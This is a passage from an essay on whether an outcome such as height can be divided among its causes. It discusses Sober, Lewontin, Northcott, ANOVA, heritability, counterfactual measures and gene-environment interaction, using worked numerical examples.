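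Real growth seems to work differently from the particles. A child's cells follow genetic instructions to build bone out of food, so every centimetre of the child comes from both the instructions and the food.

### Additivity and the cannon

Sober holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intrinsic answer to how much each cause contributed. A variation on Lewontin's two bricklayers shows why it isn't necessary. Suppose that, as before, one man lays 300 bricks alone and the other lays 200. When they work side by side, each tries to outdo the other, and they lay 350 and 230. The wall has 580 bricks, 80 more than their solo totals combined, so the two men interact. But anyone who watched them can still count the bricks each man laid.

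Contribution also differs from difference made in the case of the competitive bricklayers. The first man contributed 350 bricks. His solo effect is 300, and his removal effect is 380, because without him the other man would have laid only 200. All three figures are correct, but only his contribution is the number of bricks he laid.

The nine-cell table shows why additivity isn't sufficient. Genotype 3 adds 10 cm in every environment, and environment 1 takes 10 cm from every genotype, so the table is additive. Heritability still goes from zero to 100% when the neighbours change, and we can't tell from the table how many of Jane's centimetres came from her genes.

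A cannon is a harder test, because physicists know exactly how its causes work together. On flat ground, ignoring air resistance, the distance a cannonball travels is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed at which the ball leaves the barrel, θ is the angle of the barrel and g is the acceleration due to gravity, here rounded to 10 metres per second squared.

| | Barrel at 15° | Barrel at 45° |
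|---|---|---|
| 100 metres per second | 500 m | 1,000 m |
| 200 metres per second | 2,000 m | 4,000 m |

The speed and the angle interact when distance is measured in metres, because raising the barrel adds 500 m to the slow shot and 2,000 m to the fast one. But raising the barrel doubles the distance at either speed, and doubling the speed quadruples it at either angle. The two causes are therefore additive on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count as equal steps.

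The effects add on that scale, but we can't work out from this how many of the 4,000 m came from the speed. A ball with no speed goes nowhere at any angle, and every shot has some angle. The best shot goes eight times as far as the worst, which is three doublings, and we could attribute two of them to the speed and one to the angle. That is a fair account of the difference between those two shots. But if the weaker shot had been fired at 30°, raising the barrel to 45° would have added only 15% to the distance, and the split would have been very different even though the 4,000 m shot was exactly the same.

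A small change to the cannon example gives an intrinsic answer. If the cannon is on a railway wagon moving at 20 metres per second and fires straight ahead at 100 metres per second, the ball travels at 120 metres per second over the ground, and the wagon supplied 20 of them. The wagon and the powder both add forward speed, whereas the angle of a barrel only determines how much of the existing speed is directed upwards.

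### Whether this corrects Lewontin

Sober's argument corrects the principle Lewontin stated. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, quote Lewontin's statement that only "utterly independent" causes can have quantitative shares of an individual event. The competitive bricklayers are not independent, yet each man laid a definite number of bricks. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez think much of the debate about genes and environment rests on the same mistaken inference, from the fact that causes depend on each other to the conclusion that their effects can't be compared.

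Lewontin could reply that the first man laid 50 more bricks than he would have laid alone because the other man was there, so the other man arguably deserves some credit for those 50. Counting bricks shows who laid each one, but not what caused him to lay it. Likewise, if good food made Jane's genes release more height particles, a count by origin would credit the extra particles to her genes, even though they exist because of the food. Dividing responsibility for the extra bricks means dividing it between two causes that were both needed, so Lewontin's objection applies again.

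Counting gives a definite answer, but to a narrower question than the one Lewontin had in mind. Lewontin and Sober agree that, for real organisms, Jane's height cannot be divided into shares due to genes and environment. Sober also explains why one man mixing mortar while another lays bricks differs from two men laying bricks. Lewontin's exception for parallel norms of reaction still holds, but only for estimating effects. Even when genes and environment are additive, an ANOVA cannot divide one person's height between them.

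Sober's point did not displace the older idea, even among people who worked with him. Wright commented to the students that relative importance has a precise meaning when causes are additive but not when the outcome occurs only if all the causes take certain values, a view much closer to Lewontin's.

### What counts as a currency

The common-currency condition is hard to state precisely. If it requires only that the causes affect the same thing, genes and environment meet it, because both affect height in centimetres. If it requires them to work by the same mechanism, gravity and electricity do not meet it, because gravity depends on mass and electricity on charge.

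Northcott (2005) argues in *Comparing apples with oranges* that the condition is wrong in any case. He imagines calling his small dog on a windy heath. The dog starts to run back just as a huge gust of wind blows it in the same direction. We cannot equate a unit of calling with a unit of wind, since the call works through the dog's brain and the wind simply pushes its body. But we can easily compare how far the dog moved because of each.

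A defender of Sober could answer that both causes ultimately act through force, since the dog's legs push against the ground and the wind pushes against the dog. Northcott suspects that this sort of answer is empty. He asks whether anyone can measure a force except through a common effect such as acceleration. If not, force is no more a currency than height is.

One way to repair the condition is to require that the causes supply amounts of the same quantity, that these amounts add up, and that the causes affect the outcome only through the total. If the amounts are A and B, the outcome is f(A + B) for some function f. The particle, the height particles, the cannon on the wagon and the dog all meet this requirement. Real genes and environments do not, as far as anyone knows. Whether the components of a neural network do is a question for later. This version is precise enough to test, but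 it doesn't specify f.

Northcott would replace commensurability with what he calls separability. Two causes are separable if at least one of them could have produced some of the effect without the other. The two causes in the dog example are separable, but genes and environment are not. Separability is a good guide to when a comparison of strengths will be interesting, but it does not determine how to divide an outcome between causes. Suppose that one cause alone produces 10 units, another alone produces 20, and the two together produce 50. They are separable, and the second is plainly stronger, but the definition provides no way to allocate the other 20 units.

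### When the outcome is not proportional to the count

Sober's particle example is convincing partly because we naturally imagine that each particle adds the same amount of height. Suppose instead that each new particle adds less than the one before, so that a plant's height in centimetres is ten times the square root of the number of particles. A plant that gets 36 particles from its genes and 64 from its environment has 100 particles and is 100 cm tall.

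| | Genes | Environment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles supplied | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Solo effect | 60 cm | 80 cm | 140 cm |
| Removal effect | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |

The genes supplied 36% of the particles, but it is less clear that they supplied 36 of the 100 cm. With only the genes' particles the plant would have been 60 cm tall, and without them it would have been only 20 cm shorter. One can defend 36 cm by saying that the particles are all alike, so each should be credited with an equal part of the height. This rule is reasonable, but it is an additional assumption that the count of particles does not establish. Northcott makes a related complaint in a footnote. He thinks the particles would help only to the extent that they had separable effects on the plant's final height, and that their commensurability is irrelevant.

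In Northcott's strongest example, the outcome either happens or doesn't. Two lightning bolts, one more energetic than the other, strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start a reaction, but together they do. Their contributions can be measured in the same unit, so if the reaction needs 8 units of energy and the bolts deliver 6 and 4, the large bolt supplied 60% of the energy. Northcott denies that it was 60% responsible for the reaction, or even more responsible than the small one, because the reaction would not have happened if either bolt had been missing.

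Mill noticed a similar problem with the idea that effects are proportional to their causes. If a certain amount of heat expands a body, twice that amount melts it, and three times that amount decomposes it, then the three effects have no ratio to compare with the ratio between the amounts of heat.

Sober's condition still holds in these examples as a claim about what the causes supplied, here energy or particles. These contributions determine shares of the outcome only if the outcome is proportional to their total.

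### Several currencies at once

Contributions to an outcome can also be measured in more than one way. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) describe a paper for which one author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Hours and words can be added up across the authors, though perhaps ideas cannot. Baron and colleagues respond to the question of who contributed most by asking "contributed more what?"

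Baron and colleagues conclude that causation itself does not come in degrees, at least for single events. In an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, two people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of one person's liquid reaches the water, and all but a drop of the other's evaporates. Baron and colleagues would say that the first person caused more pollution, and they see no need to add that this person was *more of a cause* of it. Their answer depends on how many litres reach the lake, which is the sort of measure Sober asked for.

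Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful without a unique measure. They point to psychological experiments in which people readily rate how far one event caused another, and the ratings follow stable patterns. In one kind of experiment, a player wins a prize that requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, and people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. If either result would have been enough and both occur, people rate the more probable one higher.

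These findings are good evidence that people think causes contribute to single events in degrees. They aren't evidence that each cause has an intrinsic share of the outcome, because the six and the heads played the same part in the win. The ratings differ because of how likely each result was beforehand, which depends on what else might have happened.

### What else changes when a force goes away

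Even in Newtonian cases, an outcome is not always the sum of each force's separate effects. Suppose that Mill's two forces carry the body 3 m north and 4 m east. Its change of position is the sum of these two parts, but its distance from the starting point is 5 m. The solo effects on that distance are 3 m and 4 m, which add up to 7 m. The removal effects are only 1 m for the northward force and 2 m for the eastward force. Percentages such as 60% for gravity are possible because both forces pointed the same way. If the two had been equal and opposite, each would still have had its full effect in Mill's sense, but there would have been no acceleration to take a percentage of.

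A backup force causes a more serious problem. Suppose gravity and electricity accelerate the particle at 6 and 4 as before, but a magnet switches on whenever gravity is absent and accelerates the particle at 6 in the same direction. Gravity is present, so the magnet stays off and the particle accelerates at 10.

Gravity still contributed 6, but the difference it made is now ambiguous. If the magnet stays off when gravity is removed, the acceleration falls to 4, so gravity made a difference of 6. If the switch turns the magnet on, the acceleration remains 10, so gravity made no difference. Gravity's contribution can therefore differ from the difference it made, even though the same two forces act on the particle as before. To determine the difference it made, we have to specify whether the magnet may turn on, just as we had to specify which other genes Jane might have had.

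## Causal strength relative to a stated alternative

Sober thought that we can say how much difference Jane's genes made to her height only after specifying which other genes she might have had. Northcott makes that specification part of the definition of causal strength. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual state of the cause, C₀ is the *contrast*, meaning the alternative state that we compare with the actual one, and W stands for the background conditions. The background has to be the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment. Nobody could find out what a fertilizer does by adding it and moving the plant to better soil at the same time.

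A cause has no single strength. Fertilizer might add little to a plant's height in poor soil and a lot in rich soil. Its strength also depends on whether we compare it with no fertilizer or with a cheaper brand. The alternative is often the absence of the cause, but some causes, such as temperature, cannot be absent.

Northcott applies the formula to a table of invented plant heights, built in the same way as the corn table described earlier.

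| | Genetically modified breed | Normal breed | Old breed | Mean for fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fertilizer | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Average fertilizer | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Cheap fertilizer | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean for breed | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

Expensive fertilizer produces 30 more units than average fertilizer with any breed, so its strength relative to average fertilizer is 30. The modified breed has a strength of 5 relative to the normal one.

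ANOVA compares the marginal means with the overall mean of 50. The sum of squares is 3 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400 for fertilizer and 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150 for breed. By this measure, fertilizer is the stronger cause by a factor of 36.

### Which upgrade to buy

Suppose a farmer now grows equal numbers of all nine combinations and can afford to change either the mix of fertilizers or the mix of breeds. The table shows four possible changes.

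| Change | New mix | Gain in mean height |
|---|---|---|
| Small fertilizer upgrade | 40% expensive, 30% average, 30% cheap | 3 |
| Larger fertilizer upgrade | 50% expensive, 25% average, 25% cheap | 7.5 |
| Partial breed upgrade | two thirds modified, one sixth normal, one sixth old | 2.5 |
| Full breed upgrade | all modified | 5 |

If the same money buys either the larger fertilizer upgrade or the partial breed upgrade, the farmer should choose fertilizer, because it gains 7.5 units and breed gains 2.5. If the choice is between the small fertilizer upgrade and the full breed upgrade, the farmer should choose breed, because it gains 5 units and fertilizer gains 3. ANOVA attributes 5,400 to fertilizer and 150 to breed in both cases.

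The causes in this table don't interact, so their norms of reaction are parallel, and Lewontin accepted that ANOVA can estimate the effects of causes in that case. The farmer still can't use the variance shares to decide which cause to change, because the shares depend on the spread of fertilizers and breeds already in the field, not on the alternatives for sale.

ANOVA correctly describes the existing variation, and fertilizer would produce the larger gain, 30 units against 5, if the farmer could give every plant the best of either factor. But the farmer can't afford that, and a variance share doesn't reflect a budget. The means in the margins of the table are more useful because, with no interaction, they are enough to calculate all four gains. Northcott accepts the data and objects only to how ANOVA analyzes them.

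Interaction makes the advice worse. In an example from Northcott's earlier paper, a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old plant strain, which yield 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse alone would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain alone to 8, but the two together would yield only 2, because the new strain does badly in the new greenhouse. If the farmer can afford only one change, it should be the strain. Yet ANOVA gives strain a score of zero, because the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, and it gives greenhouse a score of 4. The averages include the combination that yields 2, even though the farmer can't afford it.

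No sensible statistician would give that advice, because the interaction sum of squares is 16 out of a total of 20. Northcott anticipates this reply and answers that if people have to use common sense to override ANOVA's results, those results can't be what causal strength means.

### Apportioning one plant's height

Because the formula needs only two heights, it also applies to a single plant. If a plant of the modified breed grew to 85 units on expensive fertilizer, its fertilizer has a strength of 30 relative to average fertilizer, and its breed has a strength of 5 relative to the normal breed. Northcott concludes that we can apportion responsibility for one plant's height after all, as long as we state the contrasts.

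Northcott also explains why most biologists think we can't divide the plant's growth between its genes and its environment. They implicitly compare its genes with no genes, and its environment with no environment, such as interstellar space. The plant wouldn't grow in either case, so genes and environment each have a strength of 85, and neither is more important. On this view, the problem of the mortar mixer and the bricklayer comes from comparing each man's presence with his absence.

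It explains well why the question seems hopeless, but it leaves open whether the strengths are shares of the plant's height. Shares have to add up to the thing they divide. Without interaction, the strengths add up to the difference in height between the plant and the stated alternative, not to the plant's full height. Compared with a 15-unit plant of the old breed on cheap fertilizer, the 85-unit plant gains 60 units from its fertilizer and 10 from its breed. These add up to the 70-unit difference between the two plants, which leaves the other 15 units undivided.

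When causes interact, their strengths don't add up to the difference in outcome. For the 50 cm plant in the first section, the strengths are the removal effects, 30 cm for fertilizer and 20 cm for genotype, and their sum exceeds the joint effect.

Northcott considers this worry in a footnote about a corn plant 145 cm tall, whose genes and environment each have a strength of 145 cm relative to its absence. One might expect each to get half. Northcott replies that genes and environment treated as one combined cause also have a strength of 145 cm, so no strength ever exceeds the total effect. This shows that the definition is consistent, but it means abandoning the idea that the strengths are parts of the height, since two parts of a 145 cm height can't both be 145 cm.

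The formula has a relative version, which divides the strength by the actual level of the effect. For the 50 cm plant it gives 60% for fertilizer and 40% for genotype. These percentages add up to 100% only by coincidence, so they are not shares of the plant's height. If every plant in the table were 10 cm taller, the strengths would be the same, but the percentages would be 50% and 33%.

### What stays in the background

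The background needs to be specified as carefully as the contrast. Fertilizer has a strength of 30 cm if the plant keeps genotype 2, but 10 cm if it has genotype 1 instead. The first figure is a removal effect and the second is a solo effect, and the formula can give either.

People sometimes disagree about what holding the background fixed means. Northcott discusses a story in which Sherlock Holmes shoots his enemy Moriarty, while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot made the difference between death and survival if the alternative is that neither man shoots, but it made no difference if the alternative is that Watson shoots instead. Northcott applies one formula to both contrasts. The same approach works for the magnet from the previous section, since we can specify whether it switches on when gravity is absent.

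Northcott admits that the first reading is unusual. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, we would normally ask what would have happened if Holmes had not fired, and in that case Watson would have. The first reading therefore requires us to stipulate that Watson doesn't fire either, and nothing in the formula settles whether we should.

### Making everyone the same

The effect in the formula can be anything measurable, including the variance of a trait in a population. Northcott gives the example of supplying a firm that wants plants of uniform height, where the variance in height would be the right effect to study. Lu and Bourrat (2022) effectively apply this idea to heritability in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, asking how much the variance of a trait would fall if everyone in the population had the same genotype.

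They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation for how it depends on its direct causes. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The modified model then shows what would follow.

In the first example, two genotypes grow at three temperatures. Genotype 1 reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15 units, and genotype 2 reaches 15, 20 and 25. The variance in height is 41.7 and the heritability is 60%. Giving every plant the same genotype, whether 1 or 2, reduces the variance to 16.7, a fall of 60%. Heritability therefore has a clear causal meaning in this case, as the proportion of the variance that would disappear if the plants did not differ genetically.

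In their second example, genotype 2 grows to 27, 20 and 13 units at the same three temperatures, so the lines cross. The heritability is now 50.3%, but the variance falls by 66.4% if every plant has genotype 1 and by 34.2% if every plant has genotype 2. As in Lewontin's argument, the heritability is the average of these two reductions. Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average has any valuable use and deny that it measures the relative importance of genes.

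The average is useful only as the reduction we should expect if someone picked the genotype by tossing a coin. But breeders don't choose strains that way, so they need the two separate figures.

Under their method, the answer also depends on why genes and environment are correlated. Take the additive field from the section on Lewontin, where genotype 2 adds 20 cm, fertile soil adds 10 cm, and all of the genotype 2 plants but none of the genotype 1 plants are in fertile soil. The variance is 225 cm². If the farmer planted the field that way, half the plants would still be in fertile soil if every plant had genotype 1, and the variance would fall by 89%, to 25 cm². If instead genotype 2 plants reach fertile soil because of how their roots grow, no plants would reach it if every plant had genotype 1, and the variance would fall by 100%.

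In both versions, putting every plant in the same soil would reduce the variance to 100 cm², or by 56%. The two reductions therefore add up to 144% or 156%, depending on the version, even though the effects of genes and soil are additive. The total exceeds 100% because both reductions include the covariance between genes and soil, which disappears when either stops varying.

### Matches and oxygen

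Lu and Bourrat illustrate the general method with a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match raises the probability of a fire from zero to the probability that oxygen is present, which is nearly 1 in an ordinary room. Supplying oxygen raises it from zero to the probability that someone strikes a match, which is small. This difference explains why we say that the match, rather than the oxygen, caused the fire.

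Northcott's formula would give the match and the oxygen equal strengths in any fire that happened, because removing either would have prevented it. Lu and Bourrat get different strengths because they average over how often the other cause is present, so their result depends on the population. On their measure, oxygen would be the stronger cause in a sealed chamber where sparks fly constantly and oxygen rarely leaks in.

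They also say that a single plant's genotype can determine a percentage of its height. In their second set of heights, a genotype 2 plant at the middle temperature is 20 units tall and would have been 10 with genotype 1, so in this sense its genotype determines 50% of its height. This is the relative version of Northcott's formula, and "determines" is too strong a word for it. By the same calculation, a genotype 1 plant at that temperature is 10 units tall and would have been 20 with genotype 2, so its genotype determines −100% of its height. The negative figure makes sense as a comparison between two genotypes, but not as a share of the plant's height.

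### How far a causal claim carries

If a cause's strength depends on background conditions, it matters how much the strength varies with them. Bourrat describes this with two terms from the philosopher James Woodward. A causal relationship is *invariant* to the extent that the same function connects cause and effect across a wide range of values of the cause. It is *stable* to the extent that it stays the same when background conditions change. For example, the relationship between sunlight and skin cancer would be invariant if the risk followed one curve from weak to strong sunlight, and stable if that curve were the same for all diets. Bourrat suggests that it may not be stable, because a diet rich in antioxidants could make people more tolerant of the sun.

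In Northcott's table, expensive fertilizer has a strength of 30 relative to average fertilizer in all three breeds, so its effect is stable across them. In the four-plant table, fertilizer adds 10 cm to one genotype and 30 cm to the other, so its effect is unstable. Bourrat equates instability in the effect of genes with gene-environment interaction.

Bourrat reduces Lewontin's complaint about population-bound results to one about low invariance or low stability. This explanation is incomplete, because in the additive fields described earlier the genes' share of the variance changed even though the effects were perfectly stable. Bourrat notes elsewhere in the article that a different mix of causes can also change heritability.

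Bourrat also proposes measuring how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears when we set the cause. This measure ignores the size of effects and is counted in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Suppose that four genotypes are equally common, and so are four levels of skin cancer risk, from 1 to 4 in 10,000. People with the fourth genotype always have the highest risk, and people with any other genotype are equally likely to have each of the three lower risks. There are 2 bits of uncertainty about a person's risk, and setting the genotype removes 0.81 of them, or about 41%. The figure would be the same if the highest risk were 4 in 10, because it measures how well we could control which level of risk a person has, not how dangerous the fourth genotype is.

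### A twin in the same environment

Lei and colleagues define heritability by comparing a person with a hypothetical non-identical twin who grows up in exactly the same environment. Their formula, described in the section on Lewontin, is the variance of the difference between the twins divided by twice the variance of the trait.

To see what it measures, split each individual's deviation from the mean into a genotype part, an environment part and an interaction part, as ANOVA does, and assume that genes and environment are independent. The twins have the same environment part, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The genotype parts are two independent draws, and the variance of their difference is twice the genetic variance V_G. The interaction parts also differ, because they depend on genotype, and they add twice the interaction variance V_GE. Writing V_T for the total variance,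 the result is

ξ = (2V_G + 2V_GE) / 2V_T = (V_G + V_GE) / V_T

The whole interaction therefore counts as genetic. This is why the half-fertilized field scored 33% on their measure, where the ordinary calculation gives 17%.

The extra part matters most when genes affect only how sensitive people are to their environment. Lei and colleagues give the example

Y = βgE₂ + E₁

where g is 0 or 1 with equal probability, β is a constant, and E₁ and E₂ are independent environmental factors with a mean of 0 and a variance of ¼. People with g = 1 respond to E₂ and people with g = 0 don't. Because E₂ is as likely to raise the trait as to lower it, the two groups have the same average, and the ordinary heritability is zero. The counterfactual heritability is β²/(4 + 2β²), or 33% when β is 2.

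The new definition seems clearly better here, since changing a person's genotype would usually change the trait. But its value is difficult to measure. If researchers know only people's genotypes and traits, Lei and colleagues' bounds put the value in this example between 13% and 87%. If researchers can also measure E₂, the range narrows to between 33% and 67%.

The result also depends on how the imaginary twin's genes are chosen. For the figures above, they are drawn at random from the whole population. Real non-identical twins inherit their genes from the same two parents, so they are more alike. In an additive example with two genes, Lei and colleagues get 67% for the population twin and 33% for a twin with the same parents. Without interaction between genes and environment, the figure for a twin with the same parents is exactly half the ordinary twin-study heritability, so the usual 80%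 for height would become 40%.

They consider a third comparison, with an adopted child who grows up in the same family but has genes from unrelated parents. The result can exceed 100% if siblings' genes affect each other's traits. They regard that as a flaw in the comparison, and it is odd for something called a proportion.

### The same measure for the environment

We can do the same calculation for fertilizer by comparing each plant with an imagined plant of the same genotype whose fertilizer is a new random draw. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, extend the definition to any number of causes in this way. In the half-fertilized field, half of the pairs differ in fertilizer. Their outcomes differ by 10 cm for genotype 1 and 30 cm for genotype 2, so the variance of the difference across all pairs is 250 cm², and fertilizer's score is 250/300,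 or 83%.

| | Ordinary ANOVA | Counterfactual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 17% | 33% |
| Fertilizer | 67% | 83% |
| Interaction | 17% | included in both |
| Sum | 100% | 117% |

The extra 17% is the interaction, which now appears in both scores. Gao and Zhao show that when causes are independent, their scores always add up to at least 100%.

An extreme example is a stairway light with two switches that is on whenever both are up or both are down. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. ANOVA attributes none of the variance to either switch alone and all of it to their interaction, because the light is on half the time whichever way a given switch is set. On Gao and Zhao's measure, each switch scores 100%, because moving either one always changes the light.

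The scores also depend on what causes what, so the same data can give different scores. Suppose a caretaker always looks at the first switch and then tosses a coin to decide whether to set the second switch to match it. Over many days, the records would look the same as for two independent switches. But changing the first switch no longer affects the light, because the caretaker adjusts the second to compensate. The first switch now scores 0% and the second 100%. The records alone can't distinguish these cases, so any measure of this kind requires assumptions about the causal structure.

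### A unique answer and a fixed total

Northcott accepts that causal strength has no unique value, and says this is not special to plants. The lack of a unique value is not a problem for the farmer, because the budget and what the shops sell determine the contrast. But when someone asks whether a man owes his height more to his genes or to his childhood, no decision depends on the answer. Nothing then determines the contrast, so two people can rank the causes in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

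People can choose whatever contrast gives the ranking they want, but they have to state it, so others can see what they chose. Someone who says only that genes matter more than upbringing has also chosen a contrast, without stating it.

Geneticists ask different questions about genetic causes. In *Genetic Causation*, Downes describes research with two colleagues that included 62 completed survey replies from geneticists and associated researchers. They concluded that there are many approaches to genetic causation, each tied to a way of studying genetics. Medical geneticists may compare a harmful DNA sequence with the one most people have, while researchers who study twins ask whether genes or environment contribute more to a trait, and answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

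Contrast-relative measures also don't have to add up to a fixed total. Gao and Zhao's scores can add up to more than 100% but never to less, because they measure variance and every part of the variance is positive. Northcott's strengths can add up to more or less than the joint effect. For the two dressings in the first section, which supply the same nutrient, they add up to only 4 of the 12 cm gained. For the 50 cm plant, they add up to 50 cm, though the joint effect is 30 cm.

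This is no problem for a farmer deciding what to buy. But a court that has to divide a fixed sum of damages between two parties can't use these numbers alone, because it would collect too little in the first case and too much in the second. It also needs a rule for dividing the part of the effect that depends on both.

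## Whether interactions are large and whether they depend on the scale

A rule for dividing the surplus matters little if the surplus is small. Many geneticists accept Lewontin's reasoning but reply that it rarely applies. They say that genes and environment could interact strongly, but that for most traits their effects are close enough to additive for the variance shares to be a fair guide. This reply is older than Lewontin's paper and goes back at least to letters that Fisher and the biologist Lancelot Hogben exchanged in February 1933.

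### Flies' eyes

While preparing lectures on medical genetics, Hogben wrote to Fisher to ask what his variance shares meant. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, quotes the letters. Hogben asked whether saying that 90% of the variance is due to heredity means that the variance would fall by 10% if the environment were uniform, or that it would fall by 90% if there were no genetic differences. Fisher answered the next day that the two statements are equivalent if genes and environments are uncorrelated.

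Hogben replied with data that the biologist Krafka had published in 1920 on the number of eye facets in two strains of fruit fly raised at different temperatures.

| | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bar strain | 189 | 74 |
| Ultra-bar strain | 52 | 25 |

If the four groups are equally common, strain and temperature are uncorrelated and the variance is 3,906. Raising every fly at 15 °C would increase it to 4,692, and raising every fly at 25 °C would reduce it to 600. Hogben asked which of these two figures was the contribution of environment. Lewontin made the same objection forty years later. The objection refutes Fisher's first answer, which holds only if the causes are uncorrelated and their effects are additive.

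Fisher conceded the point but did not think it mattered much. He wrote that ANOVA considers only additive effects, but that it would be very difficult to find a case where a fuller analysis was of any use, and that many interactions disappear on a more appropriate scale. Facet number, he wrote, "shows its sweet reasonableness" in proportional units, meaning on a logarithmic scale. He was nearly right about the flies, since interaction accounts for 12% of the variance in the facet counts but only 0.5% of the variance in their logarithms. The logarithmic figure is small because warming divides the count by similar factors in the two strains, 2.6 and 2.1. On the logarithmic scale, keeping every fly at one temperature reduces the variance by 21% or 44%, depending on the temperature.

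Two years later, Fisher complained to a colleague that Hogben was "making a great song" about interactions of "possible, but unproved, importance". He argued that geneticists count only the additive part of the genetic effect as genetic, so they "make a present to the environmentalists" of the interaction. The larger the interactions are, he reasoned, the more geneticists must be underestimating the effect of genes.

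That is true of a crop trial in which every variety grows with every manure, but it can fail for twins. Identical twins raised together share their genes and their home, so they also share any interaction between the two. Fraternal twins share the home but only about half the genes, and so about half the interaction. Twin researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, which counts the whole interaction between genes and the shared home as genetic. According to a comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a paper led by the geneticist Peter Visscher concluded that interactions with the environment have very likely inflated twin estimates of the heritability of body mass index.

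### The case that interactions are small

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability against Lewontin since the 1990s. Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, calls the difficulties about interaction and about estimates that hold only for one population "greatly exaggerated", and adds that, so far as they are sound, they may do more damage to people who explain behaviour by the environment. This is at least partly right, because if interaction invalidates a heritability of 60%, it also invalidates the claim that upbringing and circumstances account for the other 40%.

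In *A tangle of interactions* (2005), Sesardic also accuses critics of exploiting an ambiguity between causes that are both needed and causes whose effects are not additive. The same ambiguity weakens Lewontin's argument about single events. Sesardic's example of non-additive effects is a divorce that affects children differently depending on their personalities.

So the question is how often genes and environment interact in the second sense. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) finds no empirical evidence for Sesardic's claim that additivity is not rare. Sesardic cites researchers who found it difficult to detect interactions in human behaviour, but Oftedal says several of them show only that heritability analysis traditionally ignores interactions. Lewontin's evidence came from fruit flies and plants, and Oftedal thinks it is an open question whether it applies to human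 behaviour.

For a long time, behavioural geneticists mostly shared Sesardic's view. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter, in a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Nature, Nurture, Nuance*, recalled a "general wisdom" that gene-environment interactions were so rare and minor that researchers could ignore them. Rutter expected them to prove major, and cited a New Zealand study in which people's genes affected whether stress and childhood maltreatment led to depression. Much larger studies later failed to reproduce the depression result, so that example now supports the older view.

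The evidence is better for interactions between genes, which are of two kinds. In *dominance*, a second copy of a gene variant has a different effect from the first. In *epistasis*, the effect of one variant depends on which variants a person has elsewhere in the genome. The geneticist Sasha Gusev reviews the evidence in *Beneath the surface of the sum*.

- Two studies, one of 50 traits and one of 1,060, estimated how much of the variance comes from dominance among common variants. The average was about zero.
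- A 2025 study by Jabalameli and colleagues looked for epistasis among about 1,000 common variants associated with height, in some 3.6 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. It found none.
- A 2023 study tested whether the effect of each variant depends on the rest of the genome. It found less than one significant case per trait.

Gusev was surprised that rare variants with large effects also combine additively with common ones. Rare mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes disable DNA repair and greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Fahed and colleagues asked whether common variants matter less to women who carry such mutations. They combined the common variants into a risk score. Each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.44 in carriers and 1.57 in non-carriers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Odds ratios measure proportional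 changes, so the effects add on a logarithmic scale. The same increase in score raises a carrier's absolute risk much more, because her risk is higher to begin with.

These results concern interactions between genes, whereas Lewontin was writing about interactions between genes and environments. The effects of two variants can add up perfectly in everyone even if both effects are larger in people who eat badly. The evidence on gene-environment interactions is more mixed, and the same blog comment cites studies that found them for educational attainment, IQ and body mass index.

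### How a small variance can hide a large interaction

Suppose that a mortar mixer and a bricklayer each come to work on 90% of days, independently of each other, and that a wall goes up only when both are there. ANOVA attributes 47% of the day-to-day variance in walls built to the mixer's attendance, 47% to the bricklayer's and only 5% to their interaction. Yet the two causes are far from additive, because neither worker can build a wall alone. Lewontin used the mixer and the bricklayer to show that some outcomes can't be divided among their causes.

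The reason is in the formula. With two causes that are independent and have two states each, the interaction variance is

V = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × s²

where p and q are the proportions of cases in which each cause is present, and s is the surplus. In the field where 90% of the plants get fertilizer, this is 0.25 × 0.09 × 20² = 9 cm², or 7% of the total. Yet fertilizer does three times as much for one genotype as for the other. Because nearly every plant is fertilized, ANOVA counts most of the surplus as part of genotype 2's average advantage, and only the remainder as interaction.

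*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) disputes the common argument that epistasis is unimportant because most genetic variance is additive. Geneticists calculate additive variance by fitting the best straight line to the trait against the number of copies of a variant, and they assign only the remaining genetic variance to dominance or epistasis. Additive variance is therefore large almost regardless of how the genes work.

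A gene variant that adds 10 cm to a plant's height, whether the plant has one copy or two, is completely dominant, so the effects of the two copies are far from additive. If the variant makes up 10% of the copies of the gene in the population and plants mate at random, 95% of the genetic variance is still additive, because hardly any plants have two copies. The additive share is 67% if the variant makes up half the copies and 18% if it makes up 90%.

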